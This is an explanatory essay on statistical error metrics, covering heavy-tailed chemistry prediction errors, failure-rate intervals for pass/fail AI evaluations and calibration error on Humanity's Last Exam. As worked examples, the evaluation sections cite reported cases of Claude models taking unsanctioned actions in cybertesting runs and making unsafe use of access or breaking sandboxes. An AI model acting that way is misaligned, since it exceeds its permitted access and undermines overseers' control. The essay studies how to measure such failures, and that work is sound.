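Much of the evidence in the climate and weather modelling dispute came from simulated normal errors and small made-up examples. Chemistry offers a harder test because machine-learning models make thousands of predictions at a time, and a few are often very wrong. In this section, an error is the difference between a model's prediction of a property, such as the energy needed to split a molecule into atoms, and a reference value from an experiment or a more exact calculation.

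Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions on the reliability*, examined nine published test sets of 2,040 to 13,885 predictions each. Every prediction came with a stated uncertainty, and Pernot checked whether these uncertainties were about the right size. Pernot found that the usual check is weak because it relies on the MSE.

### Comparing errors with stated uncertainties

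A stated uncertainty u is a standard deviation: it implies that the error on that item comes from a distribution with mean zero and variance u². If the uncertainties are right, the MSE should match the average of u², apart from sampling variation. The relative calibration error (RCE) compares the square roots of the two:

RCE = 1 − RMSE / √(mean of u²)

The target is 0, and a positive value suggests that the uncertainties are too large. Alternatively, one can divide each error by its own uncertainty to get a z-score, then average the squared z-scores, for which the target is 1.

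Suppose the uncertainties are 1, 1, 1 and 5 and the errors are also 1, 1, 1 and 5. Both tests give a perfect result. If the errors are 5, 1, 1 and 1 instead, the MSE and the mean of u² are both still 7. The RCE depends only on these two averages, not on which error goes with which uncertainty, so it is still 0. But the mean squared z-score is now 6.76, because the largest error belongs to a prediction with a small uncertainty.

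### Tail parameters from 0.78 to 10

Pernot fitted the squared errors with the distribution they would follow if the errors were t-distributed. The fitted parameter is therefore the t distribution's degrees of freedom, and lower values mean heavier tails.

| Property and method | Predictions | Degrees of freedom, errors | Degrees of freedom, z-scores | RCE test | z-score test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
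| Diffusion, random forest | 2,040 | 2.17 | 7.91 | pass | pass |
| Perovskite, random forest | 3,834 | 1.18 | 4.91 | pass | fail |
| Diffusion, linear regression | 2,040 | 6.32 | 15.10 | pass | fail |
| Perovskite, linear regression | 3,836 | 2.72 | 8.15 | pass | fail |
| Diffusion, Gaussian process | 2,040 | 2.75 | 2.72 | fail | fail |
| Perovskite, Gaussian process | 3,818 | 0.78 | 0.85 | fail | pass |
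| Atomization energy, neural network | 13,885 | 2.43 | 3.95 | fail | pass |
| logP (10k), neural network | 5,000 | 4.24 | 3.66 | fail | fail |
| logP (150k), neural network | 5,000 | 10.0 | 20.2 | pass | pass |

Diffusion here means the energy barrier to an impurity atom moving through a metal. The perovskite sets concern the stability of a family of crystals, and logP describes how a compound divides between octanol and water.

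For six of the nine sets, the fitted error distribution has fewer than 4 degrees of freedom, so the MSE has no finite standard error. In two of those six, it has fewer than 2, so the population RMSE is infinite. The MAE has a finite standard error in the other seven sets, but the population MAE is also infinite in the set with 0.78 degrees of freedom.

The 0.78 comes from a poor fit, because the curve cannot reproduce that set's cluster of small errors. The other values also need some caution, because Pernot chose each curve to minimize its largest gap from the observed cumulative distribution, which depends more on the bulk of the errors than on the few largest. Also, no real molecule has an infinite energy error. The fits are best read as a sign that a few errors can dominate the MSE even in thousands of predictions.

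Some of the sets also contain less information than their sizes suggest. Six of the nine come from *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models* (Palmer, Du and colleagues, 2021). The diffusion set has 2,040 predictions but only 408 pairs of metal and impurity, because Palmer, Du and colleagues repeatedly split the pairs into training and test data and predicted each pair five times. If the five errors for each pair were identical, the true standard errors would be √5, or about 2.2, times those calculated by treating all 2,040 predictions as independent.

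Heavy tails can arise even if each error comes from a normal distribution. When some items are much harder than others, pooling them mixes narrow and wide normal distributions, as in Tukey's model of contaminated errors. If the variances follow an inverse gamma distribution, the pooled errors follow a t distribution exactly. Pernot tested whether this mixing explained the heavy tails in the nine sets and found that the tails never matched the prediction, so either the z-scores were not normal or the uncertainties were wrong.

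### Why the RMSE-based test is biased

Pernot next generated synthetic data with correct uncertainties, making 1,000 sets of 5,000 points for each of a range of tail parameters. The average RCE should therefore have been close to 0, but with the heaviest tails it was clearly positive, as if the uncertainties were too large.

The square root causes this bias, just as it makes RMSE too low on average in small samples. With lighter tails, the bias would be negligible. For 5,000 errors with a kurtosis of 9, the RMSE is only about 0.02% too low on average. With very heavy tails, the MSE still varies a lot between sets of 5,000 errors, so the bias remains. When Pernot compared the mean squares without taking roots, the bias disappeared, although the results still varied widely.

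### Why bootstrap intervals miss the true value

Pernot also computed a 95% bootstrap interval for each synthetic set and counted how often it contained the target. In one simulation, the z-scores were normal and the uncertainties became increasingly uneven. The intervals for the mean squared z-score contained the target about 95% of the time throughout, but those for the RCE contained it less than 80% of the time when the tails were heaviest. In another simulation, the z-scores had heavy tails, and both kinds of interval became unreliable below about 6 degrees of freedom. At 2.1 degrees of freedom, they contained the target only 65% of the time.

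For example, suppose every error has size 1, except for one in 10,000 that has size 100. The population MSE is about 2. A test set of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing no large error, in which case its MSE is exactly 1. Every sample redrawn from it also has an MSE of 1, so the bootstrap interval has zero width and misses the true value. If the test set contains one large error, its MSE is about 3, and the interval runs from 1 to about 7, which includes the true value.

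Statisticians proved in the 1980s that this problem can persist however large the sample. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, showed that when the averaged quantity has infinite variance, the bootstrap distribution of the mean can stay random instead of converging to a fixed distribution. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proved that the bootstrap needs finite variance to work with probability 1 as the sample grows. These theorems apply to the MSE in the six of Pernot's nine fits with fewer than 4 degrees of freedom, because the squared errors there have infinite variance. Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, traced the failure to a few extreme values that determine the bootstrap distribution.

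Pernot's threshold of about 6 suggests that, in practice, the problems start before the variance becomes infinite. *When heavy tails disrupt statistical inference* (Vogel, Papalexiou and colleagues, 2025) also reports mild to severe disruption of the bootstrap for some distributions with finite moments.

An analyst can try to supply the missing extremes by fitting a curve to the tail. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) tested this on a related problem, estimating the probability of a rare event from t-distributed data with 4 degrees of freedom. Ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true probability far too rarely with fewer than 10 million samples. Fitted tails added information, but the fitted model's bias became apparent as the sample size grew and the intervals narrowed.

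### Why z-scores behave better

Dividing each error by its stated uncertainty reduces the influence of large errors when they tend to come with large uncertainties. An error of 50 with an uncertainty of 40 adds 2,500 to the sum of squared errors but only about 1.6 to the sum of squared z-scores. In seven of the nine sets, the z-scores had lighter tails than the errors, and in the other two the difference was small.

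The benefit is clearest for the atomization energies. Although this was the largest set, its RCE of −0.26 had by far the widest interval of the nine, from −0.68 to −0.001. Its mean squared z-score was 0.97, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.01. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, had already noted that the set contains several very large errors on predictions with large uncertainties.

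The two tests gave opposite results on five of the nine sets. In three of the five, an interval missed its target by only about 0.001, but the conflict is clearer in the two linear-regression sets. For the perovskites, the RCE of 0.055 suggests that the uncertainties are slightly too large, while the mean squared z-score of 1.23 suggests that they are too small. Both can be true, because the RCE gives most weight to predictions with large uncertainties, while the z-score test weights all predictions equally. When Pernot removed the 5% of predictions with the largest uncertainties, the results agreed better on both linear-regression sets and on the atomization energies.

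Pernot later added 33 sets from *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues, 2024). They cover properties ranging from the strength of concrete to the temperature at which materials become superconducting. More than five in six of the sets had heavy-tailed errors, by a measure based on the gap between the mean and median squared error. The two tests agreed on only 14 of the 33 sets.

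A few predictions can also dominate the mean squared z-score. In a set of 5,905 predictions of material stiffness, five extreme errors raised it to about 820. For the mean to be that high, at least one of those five predictions must have had a stated uncertainty below a tenth of the RMSE. The set still passed the test because the bootstrap interval was wide enough to include 1.

*On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2024) counts the z-scores that lie within ±1.96 instead of averaging their squares. If the z-scores follow a t-distribution with more than 3 degrees of freedom, between 94.5% and 95.5% of them should lie in that interval. A huge error then counts as only one miss. The tails were too heavy for this test in 10 of the 33 sets, compared with 16 for the mean squared z-score. Of the other 23 sets, 18 passed. The test's drawbacks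 are that it ignores how far outside the interval an error falls and works only for 95% intervals.

These errors are all in predictions of physical quantities. They show that heavy tails are common in one area of machine learning and can break standard methods, but they are not evidence that errors in language model evaluations, such as errors in predicted benchmark scores, have similar tails.

### How much RMSE and MAE varied in practice

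The data of Jacobs and colleagues also allow a direct comparison of RMSE and MAE. They measured each model's accuracy on 25 test splits, and for 13 properties they report both measures with standard deviations across the same kind of split. Dividing each standard deviation by its average gives the relative variation:

| Property | RMSE/MAE | Variation in RMSE | Variation in MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
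| Double perovskite bandgap | 1.44 | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Concrete strength | 1.45 | 8.6% | 7.1% |
| Perovskite conductivity | 1.90 | 6.8% | 3.6% |
| Metallic glass, maximum diameter | 2.28 | 31% | 12% |

In nine of the 13 cases, the two measures varied by similar amounts. In the other four, RMSE varied at least about twice as much as MAE. The splits share materials and each split trains a new model, so these figures are not clean standard errors, but they fit the theory well. With about 200 materials per split, the metallic-glass RMSE/MAE ratio of 2.28 implies a relative standard error of about 14% for MAE, close to the observed 12%.

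### When RMSE and MAE pick different winners

Pernot, Huang and Savin (2020), in *Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking*, found a case where the choice of measure changes which method looks better. They compared a machine-learning model with MP2, a standard approximate method in quantum chemistry, on the energies of 6,211 molecules. The model had the lower MAE, 1.26 against 1.31 kcal/mol, but its root mean square deviation was 2.44 against 1.67. (This statistic subtracts the average error first, which makes almost no difference here.)

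The evidence for the RMSE ranking is stronger than the evidence for the MAE ranking. The MAEs differ by 0.05, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.01, so the model's lead could be chance. The RMSEs differ by 0.77, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.02. For this model, whose errors have a kurtosis of 29, RMSE is estimated less precisely than MAE, but the difference in RMSE is much larger.

The model's error was within 1 kcal/mol for 65% of molecules, compared with 46% for MP2. But the largest 5% of its errors were at least 4.7 kcal/mol, compared with 3.35 kcal/mol for MP2.

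Pernot and colleagues then moved the 350 worst-predicted molecules from the test set to the training set. This cut the root mean square deviation to 1.20, while moving 350 random molecules cut it only to 1.89. Most of the drop to 1.20 came from removing the hardest molecules from the test set, since deleting them without retraining also gave 1.20.

### Reporting the distribution and its high quantiles

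In *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods*, Pernot and Savin (2018) recommend publishing the cumulative distribution of absolute errors, which shows the share of errors below any chosen limit. They also recommend reporting the 95th percentile, the value that only 5% of absolute errors exceed, with its standard error. Quantiles exist even for distributions with no finite mean or variance.

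They illustrated this with approximate quantum-chemistry methods applied to 222 molecules. Three methods had almost the same MAE (all errors are in kcal/mol per atom):

| Method | MAE | Median absolute error | 95th percentile | Errors above 2 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B97-1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 2.5 | 8% | 1.2 |
| PBE0 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 10% | 1.4 |
| CAM-B3LYP | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.9 | 14% | 1.6 |

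CAM-B3LYP has the smallest typical error but the worst tail, which its MAE doesn't show. Pernot and Savin left out RMSE because they considered it of no practical interest in their study, but it can be calculated from the average errors and standard deviations they report. RMSE ranks the three methods in the same order as the 95th percentile, so reporting it with MAE would have revealed much of the same problem. The percentile is easier to interpret, though, because it directly shows how often to expect errors above a given size.

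The standard error of the 95th percentile of n absolute errors is √(0.95 × 0.05/n) divided by their probability density at that percentile. For 100 normal errors, this is 9.5% of the percentile, compared with 7.1% for RMSE and 7.6% for MAE. For t-distributed errors with 2 degrees of freedom, it is about 24% with 100 errors and 3% with 5,000. Neither RMSE nor MAE has a finite standard error in that case.

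The 95th percentile is hard to estimate from a small test set, since only about five of every 100 errors lie above it. Pernot and Savin advise against trusting the estimate with fewer than about 100 points. The percentile also stays the same if the worst 5% of errors become ten times larger, so a user concerned about extreme failures needs higher percentiles as well, and a larger test set to estimate them.

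## Tests scored pass or fail

Most tests of language models allow only two results on each item, whereas a prediction of a molecule's energy can miss by any amount. The model solves a coding task or doesn't, and it refuses a harmful request or complies. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, are averages of such results. In this section, an error is the score for a pass minus the model's score on the item, so it is 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure.

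Squaring these errors changes nothing, because 0² is 0 and 1² is 1. If a model fails a share p of the items, the average error and the average squared error are therefore both p:

MAE = MSE = p, and RMSE = √p

All three measures rank systems in the same order, because √p rises whenever p does. The failure rate p also determines the whole distribution of errors, including the tail, because a share p of the errors are 1 and the rest are 0. The kurtosis is 1/p and the RMSE/MAE ratio is 1/√p, so neither adds any information to the failure rate. The median absolute error and the 95th percentile, which helped with chemical predictions, are of little use here. The median is 0 for every failure rate below 50%, and the 95th percentile jumps from 0 to 1 as the failure rate passes 5%.

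Comparing the efficiency of RMSE and MAE also loses its meaning here, because both need the same number of items to detect a small difference between systems. The relative standard error of RMSE is half that of MAE, the largest advantage that Bickel and Lehmann's bound allows. RMSE would therefore need only a quarter as many items if percentage differences between systems stayed the same size, but the square root halves small differences too.

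### Low failure rates, partial credit and weights

RMSE changes only how a low failure rate looks, because it is the square root of that rate. A rate of 1% becomes 0.10 and a rate of 4% becomes 0.20, so a system that fails four times as often appears only twice as bad. A hurried reader could also mistake 0.10 for a 10% failure rate. The distortion grows as failures get rarer. Anthropic found one group of unwanted actions by its model Claude Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The square root of 0.01% is 0.01, which could be misread as 1%.

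RMSE is also too low on average in small samples, as it is for other kinds of error. If the true failure rate is 1%, about 37% of 100-item test sets contain no failures at all. The average RMSE across many 100-item test sets is 0.077, below the true value of 0.10. There seems to be no good reason to report RMSE for pass/fail results.

If a test gives partial credit, the choice between MAE and MSE matters again. Suppose one model scores zero on 10% of items and another scores half marks on 30%, and both get full marks on the rest. The first has an MAE of 0.10 and an MSE of 0.10. The second has an MAE of 0.15 and an MSE of 0.075, so it is worse by MAE but better by MSE.

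Weighting the items can also change a ranking. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the share of correct answers with an estimate of a model's ability. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. Each item also has a discrimination, which sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. If two models answer the same items, the model whose correctly answered items have the larger total discrimination gets the higher ability estimate, even if it has fewer correct answers.

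### The standard error of a failure rate

The general formula for the standard error of MAE needs the average squared error and the average absolute error. Both are p here, which leaves:

standard error of the failure rate = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model fails 20% of 500 items, the standard error of its failure rate is 1.8 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error in parentheses with every score, along with the number of questions. Miller also points out that the pass/fail formula gives too large a standard error when items can earn partial credit, because those scores vary less than pass/fail scores with the same average.

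The formula treats the items as a random draw from a much larger set of possible items. That makes it the right starting point for most readers, who want to know about the wider skill or risk. If a reader wants to know only how a model does on these particular 500 items, the choice of items adds no uncertainty, although the model may still answer differently on another run.

When failures are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Precision therefore depends on the number of failures. With about 100 failures, the relative standard error is about 10%, whether the test has 1,000 items or 100,000.

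If the test finds no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the system could never fail. A better approach is to ask which failure rates would make a clean result surprising. The chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.00, and because log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small:

one-sided 95% upper bound ≈ 3/n

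If a system passes all 300 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, because a system with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 300 only 4.9% of the time. The bound is not an estimate of the rate, which could be much lower. A system that fails once in 500 trials on average would have a 55% chance of passing all 300. A two-sided 95% interval has a higher upper limit, 1.2%, because it allows only 2.5% for error at each end.

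Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. This is why forecasters of very rare harms try to extrapolate from failures they can observe.

### Why normal approximations fail

The usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normal. With one failure in 100 items, the interval runs from −1.0% to 3.0%, which includes impossible negative failure rates. The author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) warns against symmetric error bars that produce such values.

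Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using these intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated 80,000 test sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. At 100 items, the normal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell short. At smaller sizes, only the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval came close to the intended coverage. The Wilson interval finds the rates that are statistically compatible with the result, while the Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally likely.

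The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over success rates that are mostly far from 0 and 1, and the normal interval can be much less reliable when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 1%, the normal 95% interval contains it only 63% of the time with 100 items, 80% with 300 and 93% with 1,000, by direct calculation with the binomial distribution. Most of the misses at 100 items come from test sets with no failures, where the interval shrinks to a single point at zero.

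Whether a safety test is large enough depends on how many failures it finds, so a few hundred items is not a reliable minimum. With a true failure rate of 0.1%, even 1,000 items give a coverage of 63%, because the expected number of failures is again one.

Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer the Wilson interval to the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated from exact binomial probabilities and tends to be wider than necessary. The extra width may be useful when failures are rare. With 100 items and a true failure rate of 1%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 92% of the time and the Clopper-Pearson interval 98%.

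Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a case with few trials. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The observed rate is 21%, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 35%. The interval assumes the runs are independent, and it applies to further runs of the same evaluation, not to cybersecurity work in general.

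### Items that share a source

All these formulas assume independent items, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or generate many problems from one template. Suppose there are groups of V items, and the results of any two items in a group have correlation ρ. With σ² for the variance of a single item, the variance of a group's total is Vσ² + V(V − 1)ρσ². For independent items it would be Vσ². Grouping therefore multiplies the variance of the score by

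1 + (V − 1)ρ

and the standard error by the square root of this factor. If ρ is 0, grouping has no effect. If ρ is 1, each group is worth one item.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of grouping by checking whether results for items in the same group tend to deviate from the average in the same direction. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger than the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so the 2,500 items gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

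Researchers who choose their own test items can control how many sources they use. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, whose problems come from templates with changeable details. Every test set had 100 problems, but the number of templates varied. Qiu drew 1,000 test sets of each type and recorded how much the average success rate varied:

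| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of score | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, because its formula uses only the number of problems and the score. With ten templates, it missed the true score about half the time.

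The effect depends on how similar the grouped items are. In GSM-Symbolic, templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in success. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the repository typically accounted for about 3%. Even so, taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points, which made the score about as precise as one from 26 randomly chosen tasks.

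Clustered methods also have a small-sample problem, because their reliability depends on the number of groups. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, resampling whole repositories produced intervals of zero width, which never contained the true score. Qiu addresses this by estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. This brought coverage for average success to between 93% and 98% on the grouped GSM-Symbolic sets.

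The zero-failure bound also assumes that trials are independent. If 300 trials without a failure consist of 30 near-identical variants of each of ten scenarios, they may provide only as much information as ten independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be 26% instead of 1%.

### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass an item once and fail it the next time. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of items, which vary in difficulty, and a part from chance in the individual attempts. Making K attempts at each item divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged.

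Suppose items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of those rates is 1/12 and the average variance within an item is 1/6, which add up to 1/4. Averaging two attempts per item cuts this total by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

Treating every attempt as a separate item makes the result look too precise. With 100 items and ten attempts at each, the variance per item is 1/12 + 1/60 = 0.1, so the standard error of the score is 3.2 points. The binomial formula, which treats all 1,000 attempts as independent, gives 1.6 points.

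Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, to remove the element of chance, because this changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variance between items. In safety tests, it could also hide rare harmful choices. A model that makes a harmful choice in 2% of attempts would make none if it were set to always select the most likely choice.

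Repeated attempts also show whether failures are spread across scenarios or concentrated in a few, which a single failure rate cannot show. Suppose a model fails 3% of attempts. If every scenario carries the same 3% risk, about 46% of scenarios will produce at least one failure in 20 independent attempts. If the model instead always fails 3% of scenarios and never fails the others, only 3% will produce a failure. A user who runs the same task many times faces very different risks in the two cases.

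It is harder to put error bars on scores that count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Qiu also measured the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. With ten templates, the widened intervals that worked for average success contained the true value of this share only 76% of the time.

### Comparing two models on the same items

If two models take separate tests, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If they take the same test, Miller recommends subtracting their results item by item and calculating the standard error of those differences. Models tend to get the same items wrong, and subtraction removes this shared variation.

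For pass/fail items the paired formula is simple. Let b be the share of items that only the first model fails, and c the share that only the second fails. Each item's difference is 1, −1 or 0, so the average difference is b − c and the average squared difference is b + c. This gives:

paired standard error = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose one model fails 20% of 500 items and another fails 17% of the same items. If the results are treated as separate tests, the 95% interval for the 3-point difference runs from −1.8 to 7.8 points, so the difference could easily be chance. But suppose the first model alone fails 25 items, the second alone fails 10, and they agree on the rest. The paired interval then runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points, which is reasonable evidence that the second model is better. Readers can't calculate the paired interval from the two percentages alone, which is a good reason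 to publish results for each item.

### Claude Mythos 5.2: 3.1%, 3.3% and 39%

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports on a safety test by Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5.2 made unsafe use of access in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5. How much these differences mean depends on the number of scenarios. If the scenarios are independent and each model faces its own set, the 95% margins are:

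| Scenarios per model | 3.3% minus 3.1% | 39% minus 3.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 ± 4.9 points | 35.9 ± 10.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.2 ± 1.5 points | 35.9 ± 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 ± 0.5 points | 35.9 ± 1.0 points |
| 60,000 | 0.2 ± 0.2 points | 35.9 ± 0.4 points |

An observed difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is statistically significant only with about 60,000 or more scenarios per model. If the true rates differ by exactly 0.2 points, a test with 60,000 scenarios per model would find a significant difference only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 120,000 scenarios per model.

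The normal formula gives a sample size of eight scenarios per model for separating 3.1% from 39%, but it is unreliable for samples that small. An exact test with about 20 scenarios per model has nearly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small test would therefore be enough to show the improvement over Mythos 5, but ranking Mythos 5.2 above Opus 5.5 would take a very large one.

The requirement would fall from 60,000 scenarios to about 30,000 if both models faced the same scenarios and their results had a correlation of 0.5. Even if Opus 5.5 failed every scenario that Mythos 5.2 failed, an exact test would need at least six extra failures by Opus 5.5, which means about 3,000 scenarios at a difference of 0.2 points. If the models were tested separately on scenarios in groups of ten, as closely related as the translated problems in MGSM, the requirement would rise to about 210,000.

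A test that can't separate two models has not shown that they are equally safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model's election-integrity results as slightly below those of Claude Opus 5 but "within the margin of error". Such a statement is more useful when it gives the size of the margin. In the table, testing each model on 1,000 scenarios would rule out Opus 5.5 being more than about 1.7 points worse than Mythos 5.2, which may be enough for a decision. Sampling margins also don't account for grading mistakes, such as failures that an automated judge misses.

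### Failures of unequal severity

A pass/fail score counts every failure as 1, no matter how much harm it does. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, nine runs included unsanctioned actions, and each adds the same amount to the failure rate, although Anthropic examined one of them at length and discussed the other eight separately.

An evaluator could give severe failures more weight, but the errors would no longer be 0 or 1. Suppose a minor failure has a harm of 1 and a severe one has a harm of 100. System A has minor failures in 3% of scenarios and no severe ones. System B has minor failures in 1% and severe ones in 0.1%. B has the lower failure rate, 1.1% against 3%, but the higher average harm, 0.11 against 0.03.

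The weighted average is also much harder to estimate. With 1,000 scenarios, B's average harm of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.10, and there is a 37% chance that the test includes no severe failure. Reducing the relative standard error to 10% would take about 83,000 scenarios. The choice between MAE and RMSE matters again, because squaring would make each severe failure count 10,000 times as much as a minor one.

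Reporting separate rates for minor and severe failures avoids having to choose how to weight them. Each rate is then an ordinary pass/fail result with its own confidence interval. For example, observing no severe failures in 1,000 independent scenarios supports an upper bound of 0.3% on the severe failure rate.

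## Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Pass/fail scores don't measure how confident a model was in its answers. A wrong answer stated with 95% confidence is likely to mislead a user, who would have been warned by a stated confidence of 10%. The Humanity's Last Exam prompt asks for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and the published results include calibration error alongside accuracy.

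*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced an exam of 2,500 questions with short, closed-ended answers, a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI's model o3-mini compares each response with the official answer and extracts the confidence stated in it. At release, the tested models had calibration errors above 70 points.

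In this section, an error is the gap between a model's average stated confidence in a group of answers and the share of those answers that are right. If a model gives 70% confidence for each of 100 answers and gets 40 right, the error is 30 percentage points. The definition uses a group because a single answer is either right or wrong, so it cannot show whether 70% confidence was justified.

### Squared and absolute gaps

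*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) defines an idealized RMS calibration error. It compares each confidence the model states with the probability that an answer given with that confidence is right, and takes the square root of the average squared difference.

A real test has too few answers at each exact confidence, so the calculation groups them into bins. The exam uses code by Dan Hendrycks with its default settings. PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, a software library's version of a Hendrycks calibration function, sorts the answers by confidence and cuts the list into bins of 100, which gives 25 bins for 2,500 answers. If a bin holds a share w of the answers, with average confidence c and accuracy a:

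RMS calibration error = √(Σ w(a − c)²)

expected calibration error = Σ w|a − c|

These are the RMSE and MAE of the gaps. The TorchMetrics documentation for *calibration error* gives both formulas but uses bins of equal width, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) also uses equal-width bins for expected calibration error. Two published calibration errors can therefore differ in how they bin the answers as well as in whether they square the gaps.

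Suppose one model has a gap of 20 points between stated confidence and accuracy in every bin. Another is perfectly calibrated on four fifths of its answers, but on the remaining fifth it states 100% confidence and is always wrong. Both have an expected calibration error of 20 points. The first model's RMS calibration error is also 20 points, but the second's is about 45, because √(0.2 × 1²) ≈ 0.447.

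Expected calibration error, the mean gap between confidence and accuracy, cannot exceed the RMS calibration error. It also cannot be less than the square of the RMS error, because each gap is between 0 and 1 and squaring it never makes it larger. An RMS error of 39 points therefore allows an expected calibration error from 15 points (0.39² is 0.152) to 39. Publishing average confidence could narrow this range, because expected calibration error is never below the difference between average confidence and accuracy.

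*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where expected calibration error and RMS calibration error probably diverged. On GSM8k, a set of simple maths problems, o3 answered 96.7% of questions correctly with an average confidence of 84%. Most of the gaps between its confidence and accuracy must have been in the same direction, which puts its expected calibration error at roughly 13 points, but its RMS calibration error was 24. o3 gave some answers a confidence below 50%, although almost all of its answers were right. When Han and colleagues also asked o3 to explain its confidence score, those low confidences disappeared. The difference between average confidence and accuracy fell by a little under half, to 7 points, while the RMS calibration error fell by more than 60%, to 9.

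Squaring also magnifies the effect of formatting failures. Under the judge's instructions, reproduced in UK Government BEIS's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a response with no stated confidence counts as 100% confident. Suppose a model is otherwise perfectly calibrated, but 100 of its 2,500 responses break off before giving an answer or a confidence. If those 100 responses make up one bin, they raise the expected calibration error from 0 to 4 points and the RMS calibration error from 0 to 20. A reader who saw only the RMS figure could easily mistake it for general overconfidence.

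### The noise floor

Even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have an RMS calibration error above zero on a real test, because its accuracy varies by chance. If the model states 50% confidence on 100 answers in each bin, and each answer has an even chance of being right, the standard error of each bin's accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. Squaring stops positive and negative deviations from cancelling across bins, so the RMS calibration error will be about 5 points.

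The same reasoning gives the effect on a model that really is miscalibrated. The observed gap in a bin is the true gap plus noise. When we square the sum and average over repeated tests, the cross term vanishes, leaving:

average squared gap = true gap² + a(1 − a)/m

where m is the number of answers in the bin. The noise term is largest when a is one half, so with bins of 100 it never adds more than 0.0025, the square of 5 points.

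This table shows roughly what a test would report for a model that is right half the time in every bin:

| True calibration error | 2,500 questions, bins of 100 | 2,500 questions, 15 bins | 200 questions, 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| 20 | 21 | 20 | 24 |
| 39 | 39 | 39 | 41 |

The floor hardly changes the reported error when the true error is 39 points. When the true error is 5 points, the floor raises the reported error by about 40% on the full exam and nearly triples it on the 200-question test. Comparing well-calibrated models across tests of different sizes is therefore unreliable when the number of bins is fixed, because the model tested on fewer questions will usually look worse.

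Fixing the bin size at 100 keeps the floor at 5 points for any number of questions. The disadvantage is that a larger test doesn't lower it, whereas with 15 bins the floor would be 1.2 points at 25,000 questions.

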